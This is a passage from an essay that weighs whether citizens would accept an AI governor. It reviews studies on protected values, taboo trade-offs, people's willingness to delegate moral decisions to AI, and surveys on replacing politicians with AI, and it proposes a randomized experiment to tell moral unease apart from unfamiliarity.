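### Trades that people refuse to consider

Small payments can't identify people who would refuse any payment at all. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied such people in 1997, and called a value "protected" if someone said it should not be traded for anything else, particularly money. People with a protected value tended to say that the amount made no difference. For example, they would say that destroying a small natural forest was as wrong as destroying a large one. The suggestion of a trade made them angry, and they tended to deny that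 protecting the value meant giving anything up. Someone who calls self-rule priceless may similarly find it hard to believe that the governor would really save 20,000 people a year.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when somebody else considers such a trade. In a study from 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on either a boy's liver transplant or the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against money. Participants thought badly of the administrator if he chose the hospital's other needs. If he saved the boy, they thought worse of him when he hesitated for a long time than when he decided at once. When he instead had to choose which of two dying boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

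Citizens' reactions to an AI governor could therefore depend greatly on how a politician presented it. Many might be disgusted if she offered them 12,000 a year in exchange for their self-rule, but the same people might see a painful choice that deserved thought if she told them the AI would save 20,000 lives.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found something similar in a real political conflict. In 2007 they described imaginary peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 500 Palestinian refugees. Those who regarded land or the refugees' right to return as sacred became angrier and more inclined to support violence when a deal also offered money. They objected less if the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

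But many people refuse less firmly when they think further. In 2000, Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people who had called a value absolute to think of cases where the benefits would be large enough to justify sacrificing it. Many found such cases and were then less likely to call the value absolute. Tetlock's group found that some opponents of a market in human organs relented if it was the only way to save some lives and poor patients got help paying.

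People may also act differently when a trade is real. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) gave people the chance to earn money by letting someone else receive electric shocks. Those who faced this choice were much more willing to take the money than those who only imagined it.

These findings count against the claim that people who call a value absolute give it lexical priority, since no counterexample would move someone who really ranked it that way. Most of these people seem to have something more like a threshold, which they had not thought about until asked. The electric shocks are weaker evidence than the counterexamples. A man who swears he would never take a bribe and then takes one may just have done wrong; he has not discovered that bribery is acceptable. Someone who changes her mind after calmly considering an example is more likely to have learned what she values.

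None of this proves that self-rule has a price. The people who kept refusing might be right, even if there are few of them.

### Machines as moral decision-makers

A few years ago, the evidence suggested that people did not want machines to make moral decisions at all. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, and the aversion remained even when the machine's decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray suggested that people think morality requires a mind that can both think and feel, and that machines lack one. They tried limiting the machine to giving advice, and making it seem more expert or better able to feel. Some of these changes reduced the aversion, but it was hard to remove.

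That was before most people had talked to a chatbot. More recent experiments have also put people in charge of a decision instead of asking them to judge one from outside. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people a choice between two donations. One would buy a mosquito net for a child, and the other vitamin A supplements for seven children. In most versions, the researchers carried out one decision in ten with real money. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, some to an AI and others to another person.

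Most people made the moral decision themselves, but they were more willing to hand it to an AI than to another person. In the first study, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and just under 7% when it was a person. In a larger study in Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%.

In the larger study, people delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real than when it was imaginary. Those who could delegate also rated the AI's moral ability higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves that the AI is competent so that they can pass on the responsibility without guilt. Citizens might vote for an AI governor for the same reason, in which case their confidence in it would be poor evidence of its merits.

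These results do not necessarily contradict those from 2018. A doctor might be glad to let a machine decide which patient gets the last bed, while the patients would rather she decided. Citizens who voted for the AI governor would be in both positions, since they would give up decisions and also live under them.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, offered participants both an AI and a human delegate in hiring and forecasting tasks. Participants delegated too little to either, even after learning that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to use the AI than the human. The researchers suggest that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a wish to make the decision themselves.

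People may also object to the way they expect a machine to reason. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. People expected AI advisers to be more willing than human ones to sacrifice a few people for the good of many, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. This objection would also apply to a human official who reasoned that way, and it may not apply to every AI. Engel reports tests of four language models on whether to kill one person to save five. Three were willing to push a man off a bridge to do so, but the fourth, Claude, was very reluctant.

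In most of these experiments, people who kept control bore the loss themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a negotiation game in which other players shared the loss. Players could have an AI advise them or let it negotiate for them, and those who preferred the adviser often said they wanted to stay in control. But a player who refused to delegate also made the offers that other players received worse, much as someone who votes against the governor imposes part of the loss on their neighbours.

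### Surveys about replacing politicians

Some surveys suggest that many people would welcome an AI in parliament. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in the United Kingdom, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China.

According to CNBC's report, the survey asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Someone who thinks there are too many politicians could say yes without wanting an AI to rule. Other members could also outvote an AI that held only a few seats, and respondents were not asked to suppose that the AI governed better or that they could never remove it. In 2019 the same university had asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about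 running their country, and only about a quarter were in favour. Because the questions differed, we can't tell how much opinion changed in those two years.

### A moral reason or a lack of practice

Someone who feels uneasy about the AI governor may be responding to a real moral reason or may just not be used to it. Passengers once distrusted lifts without attendants, and hardly anyone minds them now.

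Suppose a country gave 100 towns an AI planning board for ten years and let residents in 50 of them, chosen at random, vote to dismiss it. If residents' unease came only from unfamiliarity, it should fade at about the same rate in all 100 towns. If it was a response to domination, it should fade mainly in the towns that could dismiss the board. Another 50 towns could have a board of human experts whom nobody could dismiss. If residents objected just as strongly to the experts, that would suggest they objected to the AI board because of its power and not because it was a machine.

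Neither result would be conclusive. People in the towns that could not dismiss the AI might stop minding because they had lost interest in public affairs, as Mill predicted of people under a good despot. One could test this by letting them run their own planning for a year and then asking again. Lasting unease could be a prejudice, since some prejudices last for centuries. It would be more likely to reflect a moral reason if people could say what was wrong with the board and made the same complaint about humans with the same power.

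In existing experiments, people are also reluctant to hand decisions to another human, often more so than to a machine, so unfamiliarity with machines is probably not the whole explanation. But nearly all of these participants had the decision to begin with, and as with the experience machine, they may have preferred what they already had. A better test would give the decision to an AI from the start and measure how much people would pay to take it over.
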